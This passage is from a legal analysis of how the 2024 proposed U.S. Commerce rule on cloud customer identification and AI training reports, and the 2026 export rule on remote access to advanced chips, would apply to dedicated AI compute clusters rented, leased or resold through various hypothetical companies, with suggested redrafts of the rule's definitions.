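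Norrvik would need its own customer identification program. Tessel would have to notify Commerce before supplying the cluster, certify Norrvik's program every year, and give Commerce a copy of the program within ten calendar days of a request. One provision also requires the program to include periodic checks that customers' information is still accurate, but two others omit those checks when listing what a reseller must have.

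The Bureau could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers treat this information as confidential. It expected that educating resellers, and processing reports about them and about foreign customers, would take an average of 184 hours per American company involved.

If Tessel receives evidence that Norrvik is not maintaining or carrying out its program, or is not making good-faith efforts to prevent hacking, Tessel must take steps to close Norrvik's account. Tessel must end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knows that Norrvik has not fixed the problems. The same deadline applies if continuing the relationship would "otherwise" increase the risk of malicious use.

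The preamble describes a stricter rule, in which the provider terminates within 30 days of receiving the evidence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security does not mention a chance to fix the problem there. The regulation's text seems to start the 30 days only when Tessel knows that the problem remains, although it does not say so expressly. It also does not say how long Norrvik has to fix the problem.

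Tessel could not avoid the duty by choosing not to look into the facts. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* reads the provision as covering "actual or constructive knowledge". The proposed rule takes its definition of knowledge from the export control rules. Under that definition, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and a company's willful avoidance of the facts can be evidence of that awareness.

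Friedman reports in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* that Commerce received nearly 500 comments on the proposal. In its letter, BSA objected that American providers cannot see into a reseller's systems and so cannot judge whether it is acting in good faith. BSA asked Commerce to drop that ground for closing accounts, and questioned how a provider could assess whether a reseller relationship increased the risk of misuse. This criticism is fair because any resale adds some risk, so the word "otherwise" could require termination in almost any case if Commerce applied it literally.

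A thirty-day deadline would also be more disruptive for a dedicated cluster than for a rented virtual machine. Larkspur could lose its computers halfway through a training run, and Tessel would lose its only tenant while it might still owe money on the chips. The Bureau asked for comments on the contractual difficulties of termination. Tessel would want a right to end the lease on this ground, and Larkspur would want a promise that it could then rent from Tessel directly. The rules on foreign resellers do not prevent a direct rental, but Tessel would have to verify Larkspur itself before opening the new account.

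Norrvik would have separate duties if Larkspur trained a large model of the kind that providers must report. Tessel would have to require Norrvik to report to it within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about the transaction. Tessel would then have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 calendar days of the transaction. If Norrvik discovered the training after six weeks, Tessel's deadline would have passed before Norrvik's 15 days began.

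If Norrvik failed to report, Tessel would have to notify it and ask for written evidence that it had complied or fixed the problem. If Norrvik still did not comply, Tessel would have to suspend the service until it received adequate assurances. The Bureau proposed both this suspension and the 30-day termination under the revoked AI order, so a revived rule might contain neither. Commerce would have a better case for keeping the termination than the suspension, because the 2021 order also calls for verifying foreign sub-lessees.

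### A foreign company that buys the chips

Finally, suppose Norrvik buys 50,000 chips from an American manufacturer, installs them in Norway and rents the cluster to Larkspur. Larkspur gets the same service as before, but Norrvik is no longer a foreign reseller. A foreign reseller must have an IaaS account and provide IaaS products to a third party. Norrvik provides the products but has no account, because an account is a relationship for supplying IaaS products and the manufacturer sold it equipment.

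The other definitions do not cover Norrvik or the cluster either. Norrvik is not a U.S. person, so it cannot be a U.S. IaaS provider. The cluster is not a U.S. IaaS product, because no U.S. person owns it and it operates in Norway. The draft definitions do not depend on who designed or made the chips.

If Norrvik hired an American company to run the cluster remotely from Texas, Commerce might be able to argue that the product operates "within" the United States, though the phrase more naturally refers to where the machines are. Even if Commerce won this point, it would still have to identify a U.S. IaaS provider, and the company in Texas would probably supply only labor. For the same reason, a warranty or repair contract with the manufacturer would not be an IaaS account.

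A cluster in Jakarta appears to fit this pattern. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought servers with about 2,300 Nvidia chips from Aivres, an American server company, for use by INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. On those facts, Aivres sold equipment, and Indosat was a foreign company renting out its own machines in Indonesia. Export controls might apply to the sale, but the proposed rule would not have required anyone to verify INF Tech or report its training. If Indosat had rented the same servers from Aivres, Indosat would have been a foreign reseller, and Aivres would have had to make sure Indosat verified INF Tech.

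## What the rule would require when the customer is one lab

Even if the proposed rule covers Tessel's cluster, whether Tessel must verify Larkspur's identity or report its training depends on whether Larkspur and all its beneficial owners are U.S. persons. If they are, section 7.302(d) provides that "this subpart will not apply" to an Account opened for Larkspur's use. The subpart is the whole proposed rule, so Tessel would not have to report Larkspur's training runs either.

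This exemption covers only the account. Tessel would still need a written customer identification program, because it would have to use the program's procedures to establish that Larkspur is American. It would also have to certify the program to Commerce every year. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that a company would spend an average of 274 hours learning about the rule and setting up a program, then 91 hours a year updating and certifying it.

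A provider whose only customer is American has some basis for arguing that it doesn't have to write and certify a customer identification program. A newly established provider must file its first certification before it gives an account to "any foreign customer", so a provider that never has a foreign customer has no deadline. Another provision refers to changes in a provider's business that make its program "unnecessary". But no provision exempts a provider because all its customers are American, so Tessel would probably have to write and certify a program for one exempt account.

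### Finding out that a lab is American

The preamble and the regulation differ on how much Tessel must ask an American lab. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security says providers would collect a minimum set of data from "all prospective customers" and verify only the foreign ones. The regulation requires this data only for a "potential foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner". Tessel can decide what to ask everyone else, as long as the answers give it a sound basis for telling who is a U.S. person.

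The regulation should prevail over the preamble. The difference is small for a dedicated cluster, because Tessel will already have the name, address and bank details of a company that pays it millions of dollars a month. The main exception is that the preamble lists the internet addresses customers use to reach their accounts, so Tessel might have to log every connection by an American lab's engineers.

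The draft requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a U.S. person, so Tessel could not rely on Larkspur's claim alone. A certificate of incorporation would establish whether Larkspur is a U.S. person. For the beneficial owners, Tessel would need something like a share register, plus evidence of each owner's citizenship, permanent residence or location.

The answer could change during a five-year contract, since AI labs often sell shares to new investors. According to the preamble, Tessel would have to start verification if a foreign beneficial owner "is added to the Account". The regulation requires programs to make customers report new beneficial owners, but it does not state that an exempt account can lose its exemption. Read literally, the reporting requirement would not apply to an exempt account. The more sensible reading is that the exemption lasts only while the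 facts behind it remain true. Tessel would be wise to include a term in the contract requiring the lab to report new owners.

### Three labs and their owners

The examples below treat a person as a beneficial owner if they hold at least 25 percent of the customer or have "substantial control" over it. Larkspur's chief executive lives in California and is, for now, the only person with substantial control.

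In the first example, Larkspur is a Delaware company with ten individual shareholders, each holding 10 percent. Six are foreign citizens living abroad, so foreigners own 60 percent of the company. But no shareholder reaches 25 percent, and the draft adds separate holdings together only if one person controls them. The chief executive is the only beneficial owner, so the account is exempt.

In the second example, an investor living in Oslo holds 30 percent of the Delaware company. If she is a Norwegian citizen without permanent residence in the United States, she is a foreign beneficial owner and the account is not exempt, even if Americans own the other 70 percent. If she is an American citizen, the account is exempt. The account would also become exempt if Larkspur issued new shares equal to a fifth of the enlarged company, because her stake would fall to 24 percent.

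Larkspur remains a U.S. person despite its Norwegian investor. Tessel would have to verify the investor's identity, but it probably wouldn't have to report Larkspur's training. The reporting duty applies to transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person", and a company does not train its models on behalf of a shareholder just because she owns 30 percent of it. But the report form asks for the name of the foreign customer "or foreign beneficial owner of the customer", so the drafters may have expected some reports about American companies with foreign owners.

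In the third example, Larkspur is a French company with offices in Paris, from which it rents the whole cluster in Texas. It is a foreign customer even if all its shareholders are American, because the exemption requires both the customer and its beneficial owners to be U.S. persons.

| The lab | Beneficial owners | Is the account exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware company, ten holders with 10 percent each | The chief executive | Yes |
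| Delaware company, a Norwegian in Oslo holds 30 percent | The chief executive and the investor | No |
| The same company after the investor moves to Boston | The same two people | Yes |
| Delaware company that a foreign listed company owns entirely | The chief executive, and perhaps the parent's executives | Arguable |
| French company in Paris with only American owners | The chief executive and any holder of 25 percent | No |

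The fourth row shows the effect of counting only individuals as beneficial owners. The foreign parent owns all of Larkspur, but it doesn't count because it is a company. If the parent's largest shareholder has 5 percent, nobody holds 25 percent of Larkspur through it. The result would be the same if a foreign state's investment fund held 30 percent of the parent, unless an official who runs the fund "controls" its shares.

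A holding company would not always hide an individual, though. If the investor in Oslo owned 60 percent of a company that held 30 percent of Larkspur, she would indirectly own only 18 percent of Larkspur, but she would probably control how the holding company voted all 30 percent. The definition covers anyone who "owns or controls" that much.

Commerce has since used a test that includes parent companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new export control on data centers that provide significant computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other places. A Delaware lab whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China would meet that test regardless of how many shareholders the parent had.

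The third row depends on the draft treating anyone "located in the United States" as a U.S. person. The Norwegian investor would become a U.S. person by moving to Boston and stop being one if she went home. The draft does not specify how long she has to stay. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) paraphrases this as persons "present in the United States", which could include a visitor. A lab in San Francisco whose founders and executives are all foreign citizens on work visas would be exempt, as long as no other beneficial owner lived abroad. The exemption makes some sense because the rule is meant to help investigators, who can more easily serve legal demands on people in the country.

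### What "substantial control" could mean

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not define "substantial control" and asked for comments on its meaning. The Treasury Department has used the phrase in its rules on reporting company ownership to cover senior officers, people who can appoint or remove them, and people who direct a company's important decisions.

If Commerce adopted that meaning, every lab would have several beneficial owners. A British finance chief working in London could make a Delaware lab's account subject to the rule even if all the shareholders were American. A foreign 10 percent holder in the first example would become a beneficial owner if he had the right to choose most of the board. The foreign listed company's executives would probably count too, since they could replace Larkspur's management, and that would mostly close the gap for foreign parents.

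A narrower meaning would include only people who have the authority to decide alone what the company does. That would exclude the British finance chief and most executives of a large foreign parent. Many American labs have some foreign executives or investors, so their exemption could depend on which meaning Commerce chose.

### Identifying and verifying a foreign lab

When Larkspur is the French company, the exemption does not apply and Tessel would have to obtain:

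- Larkspur's business name and any other names it has used
- its principal place of business, the jurisdiction where it is organized, and the places from which it will use the cluster
- the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

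Tessel would need the same information for each foreign beneficial owner, although several items make little sense for a shareholder who never logs in. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

Providers would have to obtain everything on the list "prior to opening an Account", but records of access don't exist until the customer starts using the account. Tessel would presumably have to keep a running log. Larkspur's software contacts the cluster automatically day and night, so this log could be much larger than the rest of the file.

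Tessel must also verify the identities of Larkspur and its beneficial owners before opening the account. It can use documents, other methods or both, as long as it can form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who they are. If Tessel still has doubts, it must seek more information about the people behind the account, including those who sign for Larkspur. Its program must set out when it would refuse, restrict or close an account.

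The Account probably begins when the parties sign the contract, which may be long before the machines are running. Tessel should therefore verify Larkspur before signing. If Tessel is a new company, it must also send Commerce its certification form before giving Larkspur an Account.

Tessel would have to keep a copy or description of the documents it relied on, a description of its checks and their results, and an explanation of how it resolved any significant discrepancies. It would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account closes or Larkspur last uses it. With a five-year contract, Tessel would keep its original verification file for about seven years.

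After that, Tessel could rent the cluster to Larkspur without a license or waiting period. Commerce could later restrict the account through the special measures in section 7.307, but only after linking Larkspur, or foreign persons in its country, to malicious cyber activity. Providers would then have at least 180 days to comply.

The maximum civil penalty per violation is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the underlying transaction, whichever is greater. This makes the maximum unusually high for a dedicated cluster. If a provider failed to verify the customer for a small virtual machine, the fixed amount would be the maximum. If Tessel failed to verify Larkspur and the transaction was a five-year contract worth $5 billion, the maximum would be $10 billion. Commerce would be unlikely to seek that much over a paperwork error, but Tessel's lenders would probably take the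 figure into account.

### When Tessel would have to report a training run

The training report in section 7.308 is a separate duty, and the one that lost its legal basis in 2025. Under the draft, a provider would have to report when it has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. A transaction is covered if it is by, for or on behalf of a foreign person and "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in hacking.

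Read literally, the words "could result" would make nearly every dedicated cluster for a foreign lab reportable, because 50,000 AI chips could train a very large model whatever the lab plans to do with them. Examples 1 and 2 suggest a narrower reading, because both involve a known plan to train. In Example 1, the foreign company agrees to train a model whose specifications meet the technical conditions. In Example 2, the American investor has "reason to believe" that the foreign company intends to use its computing credits to train such a model.

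The definition of training covers "any process by which an AI model learns from data", so it includes further training of an existing model but not using a finished model to answer questions. Tessel would have to verify the identity of a French lab that rented the cluster only to run a finished model, but would have nothing to report.

As with its foreign resellers, Tessel could not avoid the duty by refusing to investigate, because knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. If Larkspur's business is building large models and it has rented 50,000 chips designed for training, Tessel would struggle to claim ignorance. But it might honestly not know whether a particular month's work was training or answering questions.

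The provider would have to file the report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. If Tessel and Larkspur signed on 1 March and Tessel already knew about the plan, the report would be due by 16 March, even if the cluster had not been built yet. If Tessel first learned of the plan on 1 June, the sensible reading is that it would have until 16 June.

Example 2 matters for labs that pay for computing with shares. The draft sets no minimum value for the investment and requires only that "a portion" of it be in credits. If an American cloud company invested $2 billion in a French lab, including $100 million in credits, the deal could be a covered transaction as soon as it closed. The 15 days could then begin before the lab used any credits.

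The report would repeat most of the identity information in Tessel's file and add details about the training run. These include the estimated number of computations, the expected start and finish dates, and the lab's training practices. The draft's wording is garbled here, but the practices apparently include the type of chip. The provider would also have to describe how the lab protects its model weights and list certain security incidents from the past four years. Tessel would have to get most of this from Larkspur, so its contract would need to give it a right to the information.

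It is less clear how many reports Tessel would have to file. Larkspur might train twenty large models during a five-year contract, but the duty is to report transactions, and there may be only one. The draft defines a transaction as a "transfer of value", and under a flat-fee contract, starting another training run transfers no new value. The duty to correct a report applies only if the report was inaccurate when Tessel filed it. The provision behind Example 3 doesn't apply either, because it covers deals that at first would not have produced a reportable model.

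The Bureau of Industry and Security probably wanted a report for every training run, since the preamble refers to information on "instances of training runs" and the form covers a single run. But the duty to report depends on new transactions, which makes it a poor way to monitor training under an ongoing contract. A cloud company that sold computing separately for each project would have to report each sale. With a dedicated cluster, the government might get one report at the start and then have to request more information, which the provider would have to supply within 15 days.

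### The thresholds that Commerce never issued

The draft sets no numerical cutoff for a large model. It relies partly on the definition of a dual-use foundation model, a broadly trained, general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) and could perform well at dangerous tasks. The model must also be able to help with malicious cyber activity, and the listed examples range from finding software vulnerabilities to spreading misinformation.

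The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to set the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules, and thought these conditions might include a minimum amount of computing. Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended a computing threshold that the Bureau would adjust over time. Gibson Dunn said it was unclear whether Commerce would publish the conditions as a proposed or final rule, which would affect whether companies could comment on them first.

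Commerce does not appear to have issued any of these rules, which would have interpreted a regulation that never took effect. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers including cybersecurity regulation* shows no step after the comment period. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists the Bureau's three most important planned actions, which concern AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones.

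Order 14110 set a threshold that applied until Commerce acted. A model counted if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a cluster above a certain size and network speed. The draft regulation did not repeat this threshold, which lapsed with the order.

If Commerce had finalized the draft without issuing the technical conditions, providers could not safely have assumed they had nothing to report. Under the draft, a model counts "if" it meets the conditions in the interpretive rules, not "only if" it meets them, so the general definition could still apply. Tessel would then have had to judge for itself whether a model Larkspur had not yet trained could help hackers.

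### Exemptions for careful providers

Under section 7.306, the Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider, a foreign reseller, or a "specific type of Account or lessee" from most of the rule. In principle, the Secretary could exempt all accounts for dedicated clusters, but would first have to consult the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and find that those accounts follow security practices that deter abuse.

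The draft explains how to apply for an exemption for a provider or a foreign reseller, but gives no separate procedure for exempting a type of account. To qualify, a provider would need a program for detecting and responding to "Red Flags", such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and a senior manager or the board would have to approve it. Gibson Dunn pointed out that the program alone would not be enough, because the Secretary would also consider factors such as the provider's cooperation with law enforcement. The Secretary could revoke an exemption at any time.

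Exempting dedicated clusters would be easy to defend if ordinary hacking were the only concern, but harder if the customer might be a front company, because Commerce would give up the check on beneficial owners.

If Larkspur were a French lab training large models, an exemption would help Tessel little, because exemptions do not cover the training report. Tessel would still need Larkspur's name, address, beneficial owners, payment details and access records for that report. The exemption would help much more if Commerce revived the rule without the training report. The automatic exemption for American customers also removes the training report, and it doesn't require the Secretary's approval.

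### Why the rule applies only to foreign interests

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act limits how far Commerce could extend the rule to American labs, because the president can use the act only against a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the country. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) that continued the cyber emergency therefore describes malicious activities wholly or substantially "originating from, or directed by persons located" abroad.

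The statute's main powers apply to transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so a foreign threat is not enough by itself. The statute's power to demand records is tied to those same transactions. The purpose section of the proposed rule similarly refers to accounts "in which foreign persons have an interest".

Commerce can probably require Tessel to ask every customer for enough information to identify the foreign ones, since it could not find them otherwise. Requiring full verification and training reports for a lab with only American owners would be much harder to justify. Commerce could argue that the lab faces a foreign threat because foreign spies might steal its models, but planning to steal them does not give the spies an interest in the lab's contract with Tessel.

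President Biden's Order 14110 used a different legal authority for American labs. Section 4.2(a) relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute about national defense and industrial capacity, to require companies developing powerful models to report on their work. To extend the customer identification rule to American labs, a future administration would probably need that statute or a new one from Congress.

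The emergency statute leaves room for the rule to cover more labs with foreign connections. Courts have generally read a foreign "interest" in property broadly, so Commerce could probably lower the 25 percent threshold or count foreign parent companies. Commerce wrote the definition of a beneficial owner and could change it in a final rule. The treatment of foreign citizens living in the United States would be harder to change, because the definition of a U.S. person comes from Order 13984, which the president would probably have to amend first.

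## A chip-based test and ways to redraft the definition

Commerce already has a rule in force that depends much less on who rents what to whom. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and added section 744.24 to the export control regulations. Under it, anyone who exports or reexports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a license if they know the chips are for a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power "to or for" a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there.

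This is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. It does not finalize the 2024 proposal. It has a different identifier number, 0694-AK50, and does not change the part of the federal code where the customer identification rule would go. The 2024 proposal would have let a provider serve a foreign lab after checking its identity, whereas the new rule can stop the chips from reaching the data center.

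The new rule also departs from the Bureau's earlier view of cloud computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, cites the Bureau's advice in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a cloud was not subject to the export regulations. A Chinese lab that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country. Wiley thinks the new rule narrows that position considerably without overturning it.

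### How many chips are "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the export regulations' measure of computing speed. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can theoretically perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two operations. If a chip can work with several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

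Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers. The arithmetic is:

- 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 chips.

Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 333 of them would reach the threshold. If Larkspur's 50,000 chips were H100s, its cluster would have about 792 million TPP, or 66 times the threshold. Almost every dedicated cluster for training large models would reach the threshold.

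A provider cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing the chips among several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose Tessel has 500 H100s in Norway and 400 in Sweden for the same Chinese lab. The first site has 7.9 million TPP and the second 6.3 million, so neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they have 14.2 million. The sites are probably linked if the lab can run one job across both, but probably not if only an ordinary internet connection connects them.

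How to count several customers is less clear. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in one hall, none reaches the threshold alone, but together they pass it. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to "companies" and in another to computing for "an entity", so either count is arguable. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest. It expects the threshold and how to add sites together to be important subjects for comments.

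### The same contracts under the chip rule

To compare the two rules, suppose that Larkspur's parent company is headquartered in Shanghai and that its 50,000 chips are in Norway.

| Arrangement in Norway | Is there a U.S. IaaS provider under the 2024 proposal? | Does someone need a chip license? | Who would probably need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessel, an American company, owns the servers and rents them out | Yes | Yes | The exporter, or Tessel if Larkspur becomes its tenant later |
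| An American finance company leases out chips that Larkspur runs | Probably not | Yes | The exporter or the finance company |
| Larkspur buys the chips and puts them in Dunmore's hall | No | Yes | The seller |
| Larkspur buys the chips and Hollis runs them | Probably not | Yes | The seller |
| Norrvik, a Norwegian company, buys the chips and rents them out | No | Yes | The exporter, or Norrvik if Larkspur becomes its tenant later |

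Some rows did not need the new section. As the Bureau explains, the regulations already required a license to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was located. That requirement covers chips that Larkspur buys, and very likely chips that it leases and runs itself. The regulations did not cover rented servers, where the chips stay with Tessel or Norrvik and Larkspur only logs in.

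The 2024 proposal, by contrast, clearly covers rented servers but mostly misses chips that the lab owns or leases. The export regulations now cover both, so whether someone needs a license for a cluster abroad depends little on the form of the contract.

It still affects who needs the license and when. If the exporter knows about Larkspur when it ships the chips, it needs a license first. If Tessel first rents the cluster to a French lab and replaces the lab with Larkspur two years later, no chip moves, but the change of use counts as a new transfer. The license duty then falls on the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". Tessel is both owner and operator. Hollis's position would be harder to judge if it only repaired machines for Tessel. The words "other party making the transfer" suggest that the operator must also be making the transfer, and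 a repair company does not choose the tenants.

The chip rule also deals better with a company that trains a model for someone else. If Hollis trained a model for Larkspur on its own chips in Norway, Larkspur could not install software, so Hollis's service would fit the 2024 definition badly. The chip rule refers to "direct or indirect access" and to computing "for" a company as well as "to" it. Hollis could argue that a customer who only receives a finished model never has access to computing power, but on that reading the word "for" would add very little.

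The nationality of the cluster's owner does not matter either, as long as the chips are subject to American export controls. Morrison Foerster notes that the Bureau kept the worldwide scope of an existing rule that applies those controls to certain chips made abroad with American technology. Norrvik would therefore need a license to start serving Larkspur, even though the 2024 proposal would not have covered Norrvik after it bought its own chips.

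The 2024 proposal would not have applied to Indosat's cluster in Jakarta, which has about 2,300 Nvidia chips for a Shanghai company. But even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, the cluster would have about 36 million TPP, three times the new threshold. Data centers already serving such customers must obtain a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Exporters also now need a license to send advanced chips to five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), whoever the final customer is, unless the chips are going to a company with an American headquarters or ultimate parent.

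Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. A Chinese retailer could use a large foreign cluster to recommend products, but someone would need to obtain a license before the retailer used the same cluster to train a language model. The 2024 definition of an IaaS product depends on whether customers can run their own software, not on what the software is for.

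### Clusters inside the United States

The chip rule does not appear to apply to a cluster in Texas. It requires a license only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, although the Bureau refers at one point to data centers "wherever located". Under the export regulations, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country. If Tessel buys chips made in Taiwan, installs them in Texas and rents them to Larkspur, it has imported the chips, and neither the import nor the rental is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

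The Bureau's other descriptions support this reading. The Bureau repeatedly refers to "overseas data centers", and in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it says the purpose is to prevent companies from getting around the restrictions through data centers "in third countries". In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote on 4 December, after the rule took effect, that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

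Reviving the 2024 proposal would fill only part of that gap. The proposed rule would cover servers that Larkspur rented from Tessel in Texas, but probably not a data center that Larkspur built and filled with its own chips, as in the example from Nanos and colleagues. So a cluster that a lab owns in the United States is probably outside both rules.

The customer checks differ too. The Bureau requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, which includes finding out whether anyone in Macau or the embargoed countries owns or controls them, even indirectly. Tessel would need to find out where Larkspur is headquartered and trace its parent companies. A French lab with French owners would need no license for a cluster in Norway, although Tessel would have to learn enough to be confident about the lab's headquarters and ownership. Under the 2024 proposal,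 the same lab would go through the full identity check.

Commerce has also put customer checks into the terms of individual licenses. A chip export rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) requires, as one condition, that the company receiving the chips use rigorous "know your customer" procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. Because the duty falls on the recipient, Commerce does not have to decide whether that company is a cloud provider.

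### What Commerce could change in the 2024 definition

Commerce could use a chip threshold for the duty to report AI training, but not for the customer checks. Those checks are meant to catch hackers, who usually rent one cheap virtual machine with no AI chip. So if Commerce revived the proposal, it would still need to define an IaaS product, and it could make clearer whether that definition covers dedicated clusters.

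Commerce has less freedom to widen the definition, because most of the wording comes from Order 13984. It can explain how the order applies to a cluster, but adding something that is not an IaaS product would probably require a new order from the president.

No commenter on the proposal is known to have offered wording for dedicated clusters, so the changes below are illustrations unless a commenter is named.

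### Naming dedicated clusters and hardware leases

The simplest change would be to add that an IaaS product includes "any number of physical machines supplied to one person, including under an individually negotiated contract". This would settle whether Tessel offers a product when it has only one customer and no price list. It would burden few companies beyond those already covered under the better reading, mainly firms that exist to own a single cluster. It would also be hard to avoid, because a lab renting 50,000 chips has to sign some kind of contract.

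Adding hardware leases to the definition would be much more disruptive. Valor, which leases chips to xAI, would clearly be a provider, but so would banks, equipment lessors and the municipality that leases servers to SpaceX. The municipality would probably have to write and certify an identification program for one American customer.

A minimum size would exempt companies that lease a few servers to an office. If Commerce used the 12 million TPP threshold, a lease of 700 H100s would be exempt, but a lease of 800 would not. The municipality would probably remain covered, since its two purchases totaled $700 million.

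Even then, a finance company could replace the lease with a sale on credit. Tessel would sell Larkspur the servers, collect the price over five years and keep the right to repossess them if Larkspur stopped paying. Larkspur would have the same machines and could make much the same payments without a lease. If Commerce added credit sales to the definition, every bank that lent against servers could count as an IaaS provider. That seems a heavy burden for information the banks may already have from their own lending checks.

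### A control test in place of "typically"

The draft's sentence on control of the hardware includes the word "typically", so it does not decide any particular case, but deleting the word would make things worse. A lab that negotiated enough control over Tessel's machines could then escape the rule, and Commerce could argue that a lab that owned its machines but had Hollis manage them was an IaaS customer.

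A better definition could cover a supplier only if the supplier must keep the machines working and the customer loses the use of them when the contract ends.

| Arrangement | Must the supplier keep the machines working? | Does the lab lose them when the contract ends? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessel rents out servers and maintains them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A finance company leases chips with no upkeep | No | Usually | No |
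| Dunmore houses the lab's own servers | No | No | No |
| Hollis runs the lab's own servers | Yes | No | No |

Both conditions are necessary, because the first alone would cover ordinary IT contractors and the second alone would cover every finance lease.

This change would burden almost nobody new, but Tessel could get around it by splitting into two companies. One would lease the chips to Larkspur with no promise to repair them, and the other would sign a separate maintenance contract. Each company would fail a different condition, although Larkspur would get exactly what it got before. Commerce could respond by treating contracts with affiliated companies, or contracts that depend on each other, as one contract.

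That response would work against Tessel, but not where the chip lessor and the operator are unrelated and their contracts are independent, as may be true of Anthropic's data centers with Fluidstack. A foreign lab that copied that structure would know in advance that nobody had to verify its identity. Under the present draft, it cannot be sure of that.

### Giving the duty to one company in a chain

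The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objects to giving owners and resellers the same duties. Commerce could meet this objection by assigning verification and reporting to the last American company in the chain, which would be Marlow if Tessel rents to Marlow and Marlow rents to Larkspur. This would settle what Tessel has to do about Larkspur and prevent duplicate reports.

Marlow usually has the best information, because it signs the contract with Larkspur and receives its payments. The change would relieve Tessel and add little to Marlow's work, since Marlow already has to verify its own foreign customers. The burden would be heavier if Marlow rented the cluster to Norrvik, which rented it to a second foreign company, Skarn, which rented it to Larkspur. The change would make clear that Marlow is responsible for identifying the final user, but Marlow would have to get that information through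 Norrvik and Skarn, and it has no contract with Skarn.

Tessel could also put a company with no assets between itself and Larkspur. That company would hold the legal duty, and a penalty of twice the contract's value would do little to deter a firm that could not pay it. Commerce could keep a secondary duty for Tessel that applied only if Tessel knew Marlow had not complied. An empty company in the middle gives the others less protection under the chip rule, because that rule covers the exporter, the owner, the operator and any other party that makes a transfer. However, several firms may then have to investigate the same customer.

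The reporting duty needs another sentence to cover Hollis when it trains a model for a foreign company. Commerce could require a report from any U.S. person that does the training, whether or not it rents out servers. This would match the examples in section 7.308 and also cover consultancies and perhaps universities that do contract research. Hollis might respond by supplying engineers who work under the foreign company's direction, so that the foreign company would formally be training its own model.

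### Excluding companies that are only landlords

Commerce could state that an IaaS product does not include space, electricity, cooling or network connections for machines that someone else supplies. Dunmore would then no longer have to worry about the word "networks", and landlords would not have to infer from Example 4 whether the rule covers them.

Even with the exclusion, a company like Crusoe might have to report a tenant's training because it also has a cloud platform. A second sentence could limit each provider's reports to transactions involving its own IaaS products. But Hollis could then train models for foreign companies without reporting them, unless Commerce also adopted the separate duty for companies that carry out training.

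Excluding landlords would burden nobody, but companies could write contracts to exploit the exclusion. Tessel could become a landlord on paper by selling Larkspur the servers at a low price, charging very high rent for the space and promising to buy the servers back after five years. Commerce could deny the exclusion to any company that sold, financed or agreed to repurchase the machines in its building, though some landlords that help tenants buy equipment for ordinary reasons would lose it too.

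The larger drawback is that Commerce would give up its only likely source of information about a foreign lab that owns a cluster in the United States. It could instead ask landlords for much less than a full identification program requires, such as the name and ultimate parent of each large tenant. Landlords may not know how many chips a tenant has, but they know how much electricity it uses. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 758 chips in the export threshold would need about 95 servers and a little under one megawatt, not counting cooling.

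A one-megawatt threshold would cover many tenants with no AI chips, because power use alone doesn't show whether a tenant is training a model or running a bank's payment system. A lab could also stay under the threshold by spreading its servers among several landlords, although that is much harder with 50,000 chips that have to work together on one model. Since Order 13984 covers only IaaS providers, Commerce would probably need a new order before it could ask landlords for anything.
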